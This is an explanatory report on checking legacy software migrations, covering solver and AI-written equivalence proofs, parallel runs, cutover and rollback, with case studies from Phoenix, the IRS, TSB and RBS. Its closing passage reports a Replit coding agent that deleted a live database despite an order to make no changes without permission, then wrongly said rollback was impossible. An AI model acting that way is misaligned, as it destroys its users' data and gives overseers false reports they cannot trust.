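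The example is a little artificial because it applies the rate to the whole income. Most real income taxes apply each rate only to the part of the income inside its bracket, so the same mistake wouldn't change the tax. But a benefit with a strict income limit does work like the example, and the mistake could cost somebody the whole payment.

### Why some programs are out of reach

No method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. If a program P prints nothing, then "run P, then print 1" is equivalent to "print 1" exactly when P finishes. A method that always decided equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is impossible.

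Proofs are still possible for many particular programs. A tool can turn code that contains only arithmetic and conditions into a formula of fixed size, which a solver can often settle in milliseconds. Loops are harder, because the number of passes may depend on the input. A tool can write out a loop for a limited number of passes, say 14, but the result doesn't cover a fifteenth.

A proof that covers any number of passes through a loop needs an invariant, a fact that is true at the start of every pass. For example, if the old and new programs both add up a file of payments, the invariant could be that both have read the same number of records and have the same running total. The proof has to show that this is true before the first pass, that each pass keeps it true, and that it makes the final totals equal. No procedure can find a suitable invariant for every loop, but an AI model can suggest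 one and a solver or proof checker can test it.

### How much COBOL one tool could prove

The evaluation in *IRONPROOF* covers 2,345 COBOL programs, most of them short compiler tests. The tool could turn at least one output into a formula in 782 of the programs.

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 606 |
| Only partly verified | 101 |
| Failure of the tool itself | 75 |
| Counterexample found | 0 |
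| No output the tool could turn into a formula | 1,563 |

The tool proved 77.5% of the 782 programs. The rate was 92.3% on programs that the paper's author, Dominik Blain, had written or generated, and 52.6% on other people's code. Blain is affiliated with Ironproof, the organization behind the tool, and declares a financial interest. But the paper counts the tool's failures against it and reports the two rates separately, so this interest doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

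Most of the 606 proofs cover very little. In 540 cases, the program takes no input and can do only one calculation, so running the old and new versions once would have shown the same thing. Another 37 programs read a file or other input that the tool doesn't model, so each proof covers only one of many possible runs. The proofs for the remaining 29 do cover their inputs, but an input affects a proved result in only 14 of them. Those 14, or 2.3% of the programs proved, have the kind of proof an agency would want for a benefit formula.

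The tool did even worse on code that resembles real business systems. It could not fully model any of the 75 programs in two public collections, Amazon's CardDemo and IBM's GenApp. It could model only one of their 712 paragraphs, which contained a single statement. The main obstacles were database commands, CICS fields, text fields and GO TO. The tool also doesn't handle packed decimal or REDEFINES, and it does not prove results that depend on loops. These are limits of one small tool, not of solvers in general, but a vendor who quotes a proof rate should have to say what share of a real system it covers.

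### Valid proofs about the wrong arithmetic

In August 2026, Blain compared an earlier version's proofs with GnuCOBOL's results. Of 113 independently written programs that the tool had proved, 49 could run to completion for the comparison. In 24 of the 49, GnuCOBOL gave a different value for at least one variable that the proof covered. These were the simplest programs of the 113, and Blain hasn't repeated the comparison on the current version.

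The main cause was truncation. The tool treats every number as having unlimited digits, whereas COBOL cuts a result to fit its field. Take the invented benefits program, which subtracts half of any other pension. Suppose the COBOL drops a leftover half cent and the Java rounds it up. For a pension of $600.01, the reductions are $300.00 and $300.01. If the model has unlimited digits, both formulas are simply p ÷ 2 and the solver finds no difference. If the team counts money in whole cents, the formulas become

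COBOL: p ÷ 2, rounded down

Java: (p + 1) ÷ 2, rounded down

and the solver finds a difference at p = 1. In fact, the results differ for every pension with an odd number of cents. The first proof is logically valid, but the arithmetic it describes isn't COBOL's.

The tool has a separate check for results that might not fit their fields, which flagged 167 of the 754 programs it could analyze. Many of these flags are probably harmless, because the check assumes inputs can take any value, but the list shows where to test.

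In 13 of the 49 cases, the proof matched GnuCOBOL but the Python file didn't when run, because its main routine called an empty function. The solver had worked from a description of the Python that left out the main routine. The COBOL formula and the Python translation also come from the same parser, so if the parser misreads a statement, both contain the same mistake and the proof still succeeds.

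These problems also affect the AI results in *IRONPROOF*. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 94 independently written programs, and 54 of the translations (57%) failed. The solver found counterexamples for only 30 of these. The tool couldn't verify the other 24, some of which may be correct. An AI translation that properly dropped fractions of a cent could have counted as a failure, because the model of the COBOL kept them. Including the programs Blain wrote, there were 38 counterexamples, 21 of which came from wrong starting values or counters. Newer models would probably do better.

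### From C to Rust

Proofs have gone further for translations from C to Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, use AI agents to write the proofs:

1. Compilers turn both programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share.
2. One agent works out which inputs of the C program correspond to which inputs of the Rust program.
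3. Another agent writes a proof that everything the Rust program can do is something the C program could also do.
4. Rocq, a proof checker, verifies each step and sends a faulty proof back. If the agent concludes that no proof exists, it has to supply a counterexample, and the software runs both programs on it.

If an agent claims that an incorrect proof is finished, Rocq will reject it, so false reports of success are no longer a problem, at least for the proof.

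Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol translate 519 C programs, and AI agents proved 486 of the translations correct. These proofs cover loops of any length, while VERT, an older tool, checks only a limited number of passes through a loop. VERT approved 158 of the same translations and reported false counterexamples for 120 that the agents proved correct.

The new method produced 26 counterexamples, of which 3 were genuine and 23 were false alarms. In one of the genuine cases, the C program stored the length of a text in a field that was too small, which matters only for texts of more than two billion characters. The false alarms arose because C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest possible integer, but the compiled version can give them a definite result, which then appears to differ from the Rust result. This model's flaws therefore mostly led to false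 alarms, which took up some staff time, whereas the flaws in the COBOL model led to false assurances.

A proof took 24 minutes and cost $3.05 on average, but the programs were small, averaging 13 lines with a maximum of 154. For a 312-line image compression library, the two proofs took 12.6 and 7 hours, together roughly twice as long per line as for the small programs. The researchers also don't claim full support for reading and writing files, which is most of what a batch job does.

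*Heimdall* also requires proof before accepting a translation. It converts eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, from C to Rust. These programs suit the method unusually well because the kernel only runs those it can show will finish.

Mainframe COBOL and Java don't share an intermediate language the way C and Rust do. GnuCOBOL produces C, so a team could try this approach on a translation from COBOL to Rust. But the proof would only show that the Rust agrees with the program as compiled by GnuCOBOL, not by IBM's compiler. To prove agreement with IBM's compiler, somebody has to write a precise model of IBM's COBOL, including the compiler settings. That is a large job, but an organization could reuse the model for every program compiled with those settings.

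### What AI-written proofs cover

AI has made proofs much easier to write. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). One file of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs show that the code doesn't fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

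In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. The proof covers a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*).

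Neither project proved that an old and a new program give the same results. A payment program that never crashes and keeps its messages secret can still pay the wrong amount. But both projects show that long proofs are no longer much of an obstacle. The harder part now is stating the right thing to prove, as *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues. Tolmach and Klaus's company works in formal verification, so it benefits from this view, but they have good examples. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and got essentially the textbook version of its algorithm. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

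A migration team can use the old program as the specification. But if an AI agent writes the formal model of the COBOL, it could describe the pension rule as the manual states it and leave out code K. Conventional software should therefore convert the COBOL into formulas by fixed rules, so that correcting an error in one rule corrects it everywhere the rule is used.

The conversion also needs its own tests. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the original program on the same generated inputs. Amazon Web Services did something similar when it replaced the software that decides whether a customer's request is allowed. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how the company's engineers wrote a replacement together with proofs, then compared the behavior they had specified with a quadrillion real samples before deployment. An agency that makes 900,000 payments a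 month would need about 93 million years to collect that many, so it has to generate most of its inputs.

Even a good model of a program leaves out the software that the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified compression program written in Lean with random inputs revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof hadn't covered.

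### What an agency could prove now

Some rules don't need a solver, because a computer can run both programs on every possible input. The rule that moves a payment from the 3rd of the month has only 600 cases in the next 50 years. A calculation that depends on one ten-digit amount has ten billion, which takes less than three hours at a million a second. Testing every input is better evidence than a proof, because it uses the real compilers and needs no model. But with two such amounts, it would take about three million years.

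| Part of the system | Best evidence available now |
|---|---|
| Payment dates, check digits, calculations with one amount | Run every input |
| Benefit formulas, fees and eligibility limits with several inputs | Solver proof in whole cents |
| Loops that add up or match records | Proof with an invariant, by specialists |
| Whole batch jobs, database updates, locks and restarts | Tests |

Formulas with several inputs are the best place to start, because they determine how much people get and random tests can easily miss rare exceptions such as code K. A solver that models text fields would almost immediately find the case of a person with code K and another pension.

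The team has to choose D carefully. If it sets conditions that no record can meet, such as a pension both above and below $600, the solver will correctly report no counterexample, even if the programs disagree on real records. A simple safeguard is to ask the solver for one input that meets all the conditions. The query should also include planned corrections. For people who move county mid-month, the new payment should equal the old one minus $4, and the solver should look for any case where it doesn't.

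Each proof should also start from the raw record as it arrives, character by character, and end with the record that the program writes. Suppose the new program looks for code K in position 39 of the record instead of position 38. If the inputs to the formulas are named fields such as OFFSET-CODE, both sides begin with the correct K and the proof succeeds despite the error. The solver finds the error if it starts from the raw record.

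## Running both systems side by side

Proofs cannot yet cover whole batch jobs, and a test on recorded data leaves out anything that wasn't recorded, such as a bank file that arrives two hours late. A parallel run can catch some of what these methods miss. The organization operates the old and new systems on the same live work and compares the results before the new one takes over. The old system still makes the payments, so a mistake in the new one wastes only staff time.

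### How to do it

For the invented benefits program with 900,000 payments a month, a parallel run could go like this:

1. Copy the master file and control tables to the new system, and check that both systems hold the same people and balances.
2. Send every live input to both systems in the same order, including claims, staff corrections and payments that banks return.
3. Let the new system write its payment file and letters, but only to a closed storage area.
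4. After each run, compare the number of records, the totals, and every field of every person's record.
5. Trace each difference to a cause and enter it in the register.
6. Fix the program, restore the new system's data from before the first affected run, and process everything since then again.

The barrier in step 3 should be outside the program. A "test mode" setting is one more piece of translated code that can be wrong, and if it is, the new system could pay 900,000 people a second time. It's safer to run the new system on a machine with no connection to the bank or the printing firm.

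Some teams skip step 6 and overwrite the new system's data with the old system's every night. This stops differences from carrying over from one day to the next, but it also erases a wrong running total before it can change a payment, so a team that compares only payments will miss the error.

A parallel run also can't show what would have happened after a wrong payment. If the new system directs a payment to a closed account, no bank rejects it, because the payment is never sent.

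The team needs to set the conditions for stopping before the comparison begins. It might halt the comparison if the new system would have left anyone unpaid, or if a difference is still unexplained after five working days. It might declare success only after three consecutive monthly runs without an unexplained difference, including one in January, and restart the count whenever the program changes. Managers should agree to these conditions early, because remaining differences are easier to dismiss close to a deadline.

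### Errors that cancel out

Accountants often start a reconciliation with totals, which is sensible as long as they don't stop there. Suppose the new program has two errors:

| Error | People | Effect on each | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores code K | 1,200 | $300 too little | −$360,000 |
| Leaves out a debt deduction | 7,200 | $50 too much | +$360,000 |
| Both together | 8,400 | | $0 |

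The old and new systems can each make 900,000 payments and pay out the same total while 8,400 people get the wrong amount. The net difference, the sum of (new − old), is zero because overpayments cancel underpayments. The team should also add up the absolute differences, which come to $720,000 in this example.

Allowing a tolerance when comparing the two systems' outputs can hide large errors. The program pays out about $1.08 billion a month, so a rule that accepts any difference below 0.1% can miss a discrepancy of up to $1.08 million each month.

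If the team tolerates one-cent differences for a while, it should check whether the new program's amounts are mostly higher or mostly lower. If 450,000 payments differ by a cent in random directions, the net difference will usually be under $14. If the new program's amount is always a cent higher, the net difference will be $4,500, which suggests a wrong rounding rule.

### What 30 million matches show

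Suppose a team compares n independent cases and finds no mismatch. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 30 million matches, the error rate could still be as high as one in 10 million, which would mean seven wrong payments a month at Social Security's volume of about 70 million. For any program, the formula implies that one clean month is still consistent with up to three errors in a similar month.

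That bound would be low enough for almost anyone if the cases were independent, but in a benefits program they mostly aren't. The hypothetical program takes 33 months to reach 30 million payments, and it pays largely the same people each month. Comparing someone's unchanged payment 33 times adds little to comparing it once. The effective sample size may be closer to 900,000, which raises the bound to about one in 300,000.

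The bound also applies only to cases like those in the run. It's more honest to calculate it for each kind of case. For small numbers, 3/n is too rough, and the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A parallel run from April to June might give:

| Kind of case | Cases in the run | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 2.7 million | 1 in 900,000 |
| New claims from abroad | 360 | 1 in 120 |
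| Claims for a dependent grandchild | 6 | 39% |
| Corrections to years before 2020 | 2 | 78% |
| January benefit increase | 0 | No limit |
| Payments on February 29 | 0 | No limit |

The first row is too optimistic because it counts repeated payments to the same person as independent. The last two rows would stay the same if the program paid a hundred times as many people.

Annual work is also hard to test by running both systems. A tax statement adds up twelve months of payments, so if the run starts in July, the new system copies half of that total from the old one and calculates only the rest. If all 900,000 results match in January, they still test only one year's percentage increase. The next year's percentage may produce fractions of a cent that this year's didn't.

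Corrections to past periods involve many more combinations of circumstances. If someone reports in 2026 a pension that began in 2021, the program has to recalculate five years with each year's rates. Another correction may cover a period in which the law changed or the person moved abroad. A short parallel run will include only a few of these combinations.

### Replaying old years

The team can test more of the rare cases by rerunning past months. It restores the master file from the start of 2016, sets the clock back, and runs ten years of archived inputs through both programs, using each year's control tables. At two hours per monthly run, the 120 runs take ten days of machine time for each program. They include ten Januaries and three leap days.

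The team should run the current versions of both programs. The old program has changed since 2016, so its archived payments may differ from what it would calculate now, and the team could waste weeks investigating differences that the translation didn't cause.

However, archives have gaps, and programmers may have removed rules that applied only in earlier years. A replay also doesn't cover legal changes that take effect next year. To test future dates, such as February 29, 2028, the team can move the clock forward, as in the offline tests.

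### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government introduced its Phoenix pay system in 2016 without a parallel run. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes how this happened. Phoenix, a customized version of the commercial package PeopleSoft, replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The government expected to save C$70 million a year, mostly by replacing about 1,200 pay advisors with 460 advisors at a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and 90 other staff.

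In 2012 the contractor, IBM, said that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and implement, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives in charge cut the work to fit the budget and didn't ask for more money. They removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, including retroactive pay and the automatic calculation of some raises for people filling in for a superior. They also decided not to test some functions and shortened the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two.

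The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions that were supposed to be ready at launch. Thirty were missing. Of the other 81, about 16 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. The department never tested Phoenix as a whole system. It had planned a pilot with one department while the old system continued to pay people, but the executives canceled the pilot in June 2015 because they had found major defects and could not reschedule it without delaying the launch.

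On February 11, 2016, the consulting firm Gartner recommended launching Phoenix first in a few departments with simple pay needs and running the old system in parallel. Phoenix executives didn't consider the advice before the launch. Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on February 24 and in the other 67 on April 21.

When Canada's Phoenix pay system issued pay on April 6, 2016, 30% of employees had errors in their pay. A year later, 51% did. By June 2017, employees had over C$520 million in outstanding pay errors, and about 494,500 requests were waiting. Canadian HR Reporter's *Phoenix issues will cost millions to fix* puts the number of people with outstanding problems at more than 150,000, counting only those whose pay went through the pay center. The C$520 million includes both overpayments and underpayments, which partly offset each other in a payroll total, so comparing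 totals would have hidden much of the error.

In July 2018, a Canadian Senate committee reported that unplanned costs could reach C$2.2 billion by 2023, about 14 times the software budget. Spending has since far exceeded that estimate.

Finding these problems would have taken far fewer than 30 million matches. At an error rate of 30%, checking ten randomly chosen paychecks gives a 97% chance of finding at least one that is wrong. Some errors came from requests that staff hadn't processed in time, so comparing only the calculations would have found fewer of them.

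A parallel run needs people to operate both systems. In 2015 the Miramichi advisors could each handle only about 150 employees' files, not the 200 the department had planned for, and many were new to the job. They could not have entered every change twice. The department would have had to decide on a parallel run before the experienced advisors left.

### The Los Angeles water and power bills

In September 2013 the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power replaced its decades-old billing system with one built on Oracle software. The consulting firm PwC was the main contractor. After the switch, some customers got bills for far more than their normal use, others got bills based on estimates instead of meter readings, and some got no bill for months.

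Customers found many of the errors themselves and often waited a long time on the phone to complain. In March 2015 the California State Auditor faulted the utility for launching the system despite strong signs of trouble. The city sued PwC, which denied responsibility.

Customers also sued, and the city agreed to a settlement worth about $67 million that promised refunds to those it had overcharged. A lawyer working for the city had also represented the lead customer. He had arranged for a friendly lawyer to bring the customers' case and secretly pay him a share of the fees, and he later pleaded guilty to bribery.

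A parallel run for a utility has to last at least one full billing period. The Los Angeles utility bills most households every two months, so a one-month comparison would cover only about half of them. Total revenue is a poor warning sign because overcharges and missing bills can offset each other. A better check compares each new bill with the old system's bill and with the same customer's use a year earlier, and holds back any that look wrong. The comparison with past use can catch a faulty meter reading that both systems accepted.

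### The American tax file

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faced a problem much closer to translation. Its Individual Master File, which holds people's tax accounts, dates from the 1960s, and nearly all the agency's other systems depend on it. Route Fifty's *IRS to upgrade file system gradually* (2000) reported that an official hoped to move all individual filers to a replacement within two or three years. The current replacement program began in 2009. The program had cost $2 billion by September 2024, and one important milestone slipped from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025).

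In April 2016 the agency started a project to convert the file's two most complex programs from assembly language to Java. These programs post transactions to accounts, settle the accounts and determine whether to send a refund or a notice. Federal News Network reported that staff extracted the logic from the old code in stages instead of writing new code from the tax law. But the new engine has a different structure. According to the IRS, each old program can handle only one account and one tax module (the part of an account for a particular tax and period) at a time, while the Java version keeps all of an account's modules in memory.

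The team therefore judged the Java by its output. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes how the team sorted the differences between the two systems' output. Some were coding errors in the Java. Others came from logic or data in the old file, including inconsistent formats that did no harm in production. The team could leave a third group alone as "acceptable differences", but only if testing showed that they did no harm to the systems that use the output. This rule is much better than a tolerance in dollars, because a harmless-looking change in format can stop another program from reading a record.

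The new engine was also too slow. In October 2023 it took 4.6 hours to do work that it had to finish in three. The team increased the number of mainframe partitions from two to four, and the engine then consistently met the target.

The agency would start the parallel run in April 2024 only if the engine had first completed 38 processing cycles with no defects. By September 2023 the team knew it would miss this target, and in November the chief information officer approved a looser one, to test all the key cycles and fix as many defects as possible. That kept the January 2025 launch date but left two serious gaps. The parallel run would miss the peak of the filing season, and the team couldn't fully test the year-end cycles before the switch. Fixes for any defects in those cycles might have to wait until the middle of 2025.

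The agency then closed the entry for this risk in its tracking system, so the risk also dropped out of its quarterly reports to Congress. TIGTA objected that the problem hadn't gone away, and the agency opened a new entry in June 2024. In Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024), the commissioner, Danny Werfel, said the two systems were running in parallel to check for "identical outcomes".

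That fall, Werfel put off the launch until the following summer "out of an abundance of caution", according to Government Executive (2024). A six-month delay could cost up to $70 million. The agency pays more than $640 billion in refunds a year, so an error in about one refund dollar out of 9,000 would involve as much money. The delay gave the team a chance to compare both systems through a year-end and a full filing season.

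The auditors' accounts of the parallel run differ slightly. Hill (2025), in *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service*, calls the 2024 filing season the second in which the agency successfully ran the new engine in parallel, but the plan described in the earlier audit began only in April. Hill may be counting the earlier comparisons on filing-season data.

The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that the Java engine has run in production since mid-2025, with "consistent execution" of both converted programs. This shows that the jobs finish, but it is weak evidence that every account is right. As of October 2025, the inspector general planned to review the project again.

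Michael Faulkender, a former acting IRS commissioner, said in The Tax Adviser's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says* that AI can now program in the old languages, so "we actually don't need to update code that actually works". Keeping the old code would avoid the risk of translating it, but Congress changes tax law almost every year, so the IRS would still need people who can check the AI's changes to assembly code.

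Several of the programs that prepare transactions for posting are now in Java. The agency used AI-assisted tools to improve that code and plans to convert more programs. A related project aims to replace the sequential batches with real-time processing, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025). Results will then be harder to compare, because the new system may update an account at noon while the old one updates it only overnight. The agency had also lost about a quarter of its technology staff by May 2025, which leaves fewer people to trace differences between the two systems.

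## Switching over and being able to go back

During a parallel run, the old system still makes the payments. At the cutover, the new system takes over, and from then on its mistakes affect real people. The damage depends largely on how many people the organization moves at once and whether it can still return to the old system.

### All at once or in stages

An organization can move everyone to the new system in one weekend, or move one group of customers, one region or one function at a time. A single switch is usually the fastest, cheapest and simplest option, as ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* (2019) points out, but it exposes everyone to the same error on the same day.

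Suppose the new version of the invented benefits program pays 1% of people wrongly, and staff need two monthly runs to notice. The agency would make 18,000 wrong payments if it switched all 900,000 people at once, but 180 if it started with 9,000 people.

The first group has to include some difficult cases. If the agency starts with only the simplest ones, none will have code K, and the agency won't find out that the new program ignores it. A random group of 9,000 would include about 12 of the 1,200 people with the code, and the agency can add other rare cases on purpose.

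Moving in stages creates problems at the boundary between the old and new systems. If each system pays one member of a household, neither can apply the household limit of $2,000 a month to both payments, so the agency has to move whole households together. If it moves one function at a time, such as new claims, the new system has to write records that the old payment program can read. Temporary links like this take work to build and can contain errors.

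Computer Weekly quotes IBM's description of a staged switch. IBM and an unnamed financial organization ran several trial migrations, rolled them back and fixed the problems. The new system then opened to project members, then to staff and then to selected groups of customers before the full launch.

### Converting the data and deciding to go

The *Final Notice* (2022) on the bank TSB, issued by the UK regulator the Financial Conduct Authority, lists the usual steps of a data conversion. The team finds every source of data in the old system and maps it to the new one. It cleans the data, then writes and tests scripts to extract, transform and load it. It rehearses with dummy accounts and a few live ones before the weekend of the actual conversion.

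Cleaning the data can change what people get. Two records for one person may be duplicates, or each may produce a payment that the person is owed. It's safer to clean the data in the old system a few months before the switch, while staff can still see how the program they know responds.

After loading the data, the team compares the number of records, the totals and every field with those in the old system. It can also convert the new records back to the old format and compare them with the originals. If the first script turned a blank pension field into a zero, the converted record will contain a zero where the original had a blank. This check misses errors that the first script shares with the one that converts the records back, so staff should also look up some people on the new screens.

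A full rehearsal shows whether the system can handle a busy Monday and how long the conversion takes. Suppose the agency closes the old system at 8 p.m. on Friday and has to reopen by 6 a.m. on Monday. If conversion and checks take 38 hours, they finish at 10 a.m. on Sunday. If restoring the old system takes 12 hours, the agency has to decide by 6 p.m. on Sunday whether to go back. It should write down the conditions for going ahead before the weekend starts, because by Sunday evening everyone will be tired and want to finish.

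### Why going back gets harder

Until the new system accepts its first live change, staff can discard its data and restart the old system. But suppose the agency switches over on Monday and finds a serious error on Thursday, after the new system has accepted 60,000 changes. The old database only has data up to Sunday, so if the agency just restarts the old system, it loses the new claims and bank details, and some payments go to closed accounts.

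The agency can't always copy new records back to the old system. The new system may let a clerk enter six pensions for one person when the old record has room for five. It may also store a new status code that the old program rejects. Until the agency is ready to give up the old system, the new one should accept only what the old one can store.

Two-way synchronization keeps the old and new databases current. Software converts each change in the new system to the old format and copies it to the old database. During a staged move, it also copies changes from the old system to the new one. Only one system at a time should be allowed to change a given record, or one change may overwrite another. The main weakness is that synchronization also copies errors, so if the new program stores a wrong running total, the old database gets it too.

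A replayable log records the inputs instead of the results. To go back, the agency restores Sunday's database and runs every input since then through the old program, which calculates the totals by its own rules. The replay must not send any payments, because the new system has already sent them. Staff then compare what the old program would have paid with what people received.

| Way back | Changes since the switch | Wrong totals from the new program |
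|---|---|---|
| Restore Sunday's copy | Lost | Removed |
| Two-way synchronization | Kept | Copied to the old system |
| Replay the log | Kept | Recalculated |

Replaying the log takes longer as it grows. If each day's inputs take three hours to process, four days' inputs take 12 hours and two months' inputs take more than a week. An agency could use synchronization to return to the old system quickly and keep the log to repair the data. With either method, it has to keep the old machines, licenses and operators.

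### TSB's switch in 2018

TSB had no practical way to return to its old system after switching. The bank separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers under a contract that could run until July 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving it to a British version of its own platform, Proteo. The platform migration involved no AI or line-by-line translation of code.

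The FCA found that TSB had planned backward from a deadline at the end of 2017. When the work fell behind, the bank publicly announced that the new date would be in early 2018. Its board approved the new plan almost a month after that announcement.

TSB switched a few services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, but moved most services and customer data in a single weekend. It did this because moving between two providers in stages would have been difficult and expensive, TSB believed Lloyds would resist, and customers with products on both systems would no longer have seen them all in one place. But the law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board hired to investigate, found that the board had not substantively discussed the choice. The firm also found, as quoted by Tech Monitor, that neither the board nor the executives appeared to have taken advice on it from their external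 advisers.

Lloyds was due to disable the old platform very soon after the data moved. On April 10, 2018, TSB's board approved the notice that committed the bank to leaving that platform, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness.

The new platform had two data centers meant to serve customers at the same time. TSB had planned to test them together under load, but SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that built the platform, proposed testing only one. According to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*, SABIS wanted to avoid interrupting cash machine services. TSB's technology staff agreed informally, without recording the decision or referring it upward. They reasoned that if the system passed with half its capacity, it would easily pass with all of it.

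Testing one data center can't reveal that the other has different settings, although the argument is sound about capacity. The specification required the two centers to be identical, but they weren't. The 65-page final test report mentioned that the tests had used one center, but neither it nor the two-page summary that managers relied on described any risk. TSB's former chief executive said in Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) that, if the findings were right, the decision had been kept from the board.

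The supplier assurances were also weak. SABIS relied on 85 other companies. On April 4 it asked its four critical suppliers to confirm they were ready, and three replied within a day. Their letters were partly statements of what they expected, and all but one of the confirmations, including SABIS's own, listed unfinished tasks or tests. TSB didn't ask for updated letters before the switch. Its risk oversight team had stopped reviewing the project on April 8, at the executives' request, to avoid distracting the staff.

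The law firm Slaughter and May counted 4,424 open defects when the system went live. TSB counted 4,396 but considered only 98 relevant to the migration. The firm replied that TSB had wrongly excluded major categories.

The new system opened on the evening of Sunday, April 22. Within an hour, about 40 customers had reported seeing other people's finances, and TSB took its online services down until 2 a.m. Investigators later found that this had happened to 440 customers. On Monday, only about 10% of internet banking logins succeeded. Attempted payments failed 59% of the time on the website and 48% of the time on the app. Customers phoned instead, but TSB had about a quarter of its planned line capacity, and those who reached the automated system waited about 90 minutes. *TSB to pay out £115.8m to customers hit by IT crisis* (Which?, 2018) reports that up to 1.9 million people couldn't get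 into their accounts online or on the app. According to ITPro, fraud attacks peaked at 70 times the usual level.

Online access had improved greatly by Thursday, but TSB didn't return to normal until December 10. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. Published figures for the total cost range from £330 million (*TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown*) to £366 million (Tech Monitor). In December 2022 the FCA fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. The PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620, as Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023) reports.

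In its reply to the investigation, TSB (2019) pointed out that every account had moved "to the penny", and the regulators agree that the data migration succeeded. So the data checks could all have passed while customers were unable to use their money. TSB also cited nine successful rehearsals and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But the pilot group was equal to only about 0.03% of TSB's 5.2 million customers, far too few to reproduce the customer traffic of a Monday morning.

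### RBS's faulty return in 2012

The Royal Bank of Scotland group (RBS) was able to reverse an upgrade to its batch scheduler, the software that puts overnight jobs in the right order, but reversing it caused a failure (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2014). The same scheduler handled two of the group's banks, NatWest and Ulster Bank.

On Sunday, June 17, 2012, staff replaced version 1 of the scheduler with version 2A, which was version 2 with a patch. On Monday night the mainframe slowed and several batches failed, but specialists restarted them by hand and completed the night's work. On Tuesday the staff removed the upgrade. They had tested going back to version 1 from version 2, but not from 2A, and the patch made 2A incompatible with version 1. Their tests also hadn't used realistic volumes of data.

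After the return to version 1, many jobs never appeared in the queues. Staff loaded them by hand and had nearly finished NatWest's work by Wednesday morning, but Ulster Bank fell more than a day behind. Its next batch started before the previous one had ended, and the two days' files interfered with each other.

The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, about a tenth of the population. Cash machines showed old balances, with transactions missing or duplicated. The card system checked purchases against wrong balances, so some customers, including people abroad, couldn't pay. The banks charged and paid incorrect interest, processed standing orders late and left some companies unable to pay wages. Customers of other banks also didn't receive money they were expecting. Most NatWest and RBS systems recovered by June 26, but Ulster Bank's took until July 10.

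The banks paid about £70.3 million in redress to UK customers and £460,000 to people and firms who weren't customers. The FCA fined them £42 million. The PRA fined them another £14 million, its first fine (Bank of England, *PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank*, 2014). Ireland's central bank fined Ulster Bank's Irish company €3.5 million (RBS, 2014).

The group spent more than £1 billion a year maintaining its systems, and its mainframes were under five years old, so the FCA didn't blame old equipment or a lack of money. In 2010, internal auditors noted in their working papers that they couldn't fully test the controls on such reversals because staff hadn't documented earlier ones, but they left this out of their final report.

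On Monday night, RBS had a scheduler that worked badly but could finish its jobs with help. RBS might have done better to keep it for a few more days while testing the exact rollback it planned. A migration team should rehearse its rollback with the final version of the software and a full night's jobs, and repeat the rehearsal after every patch. RBS has also limited how far such a failure can spread by using four separate schedulers for its banks since March 2014, according to RBS (2014).

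### Agents with access to live systems

People made the decisions at TSB and RBS, but an AI agent that can change a live system can do similar damage in seconds. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online coding service. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but by his account it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then reported incorrectly that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

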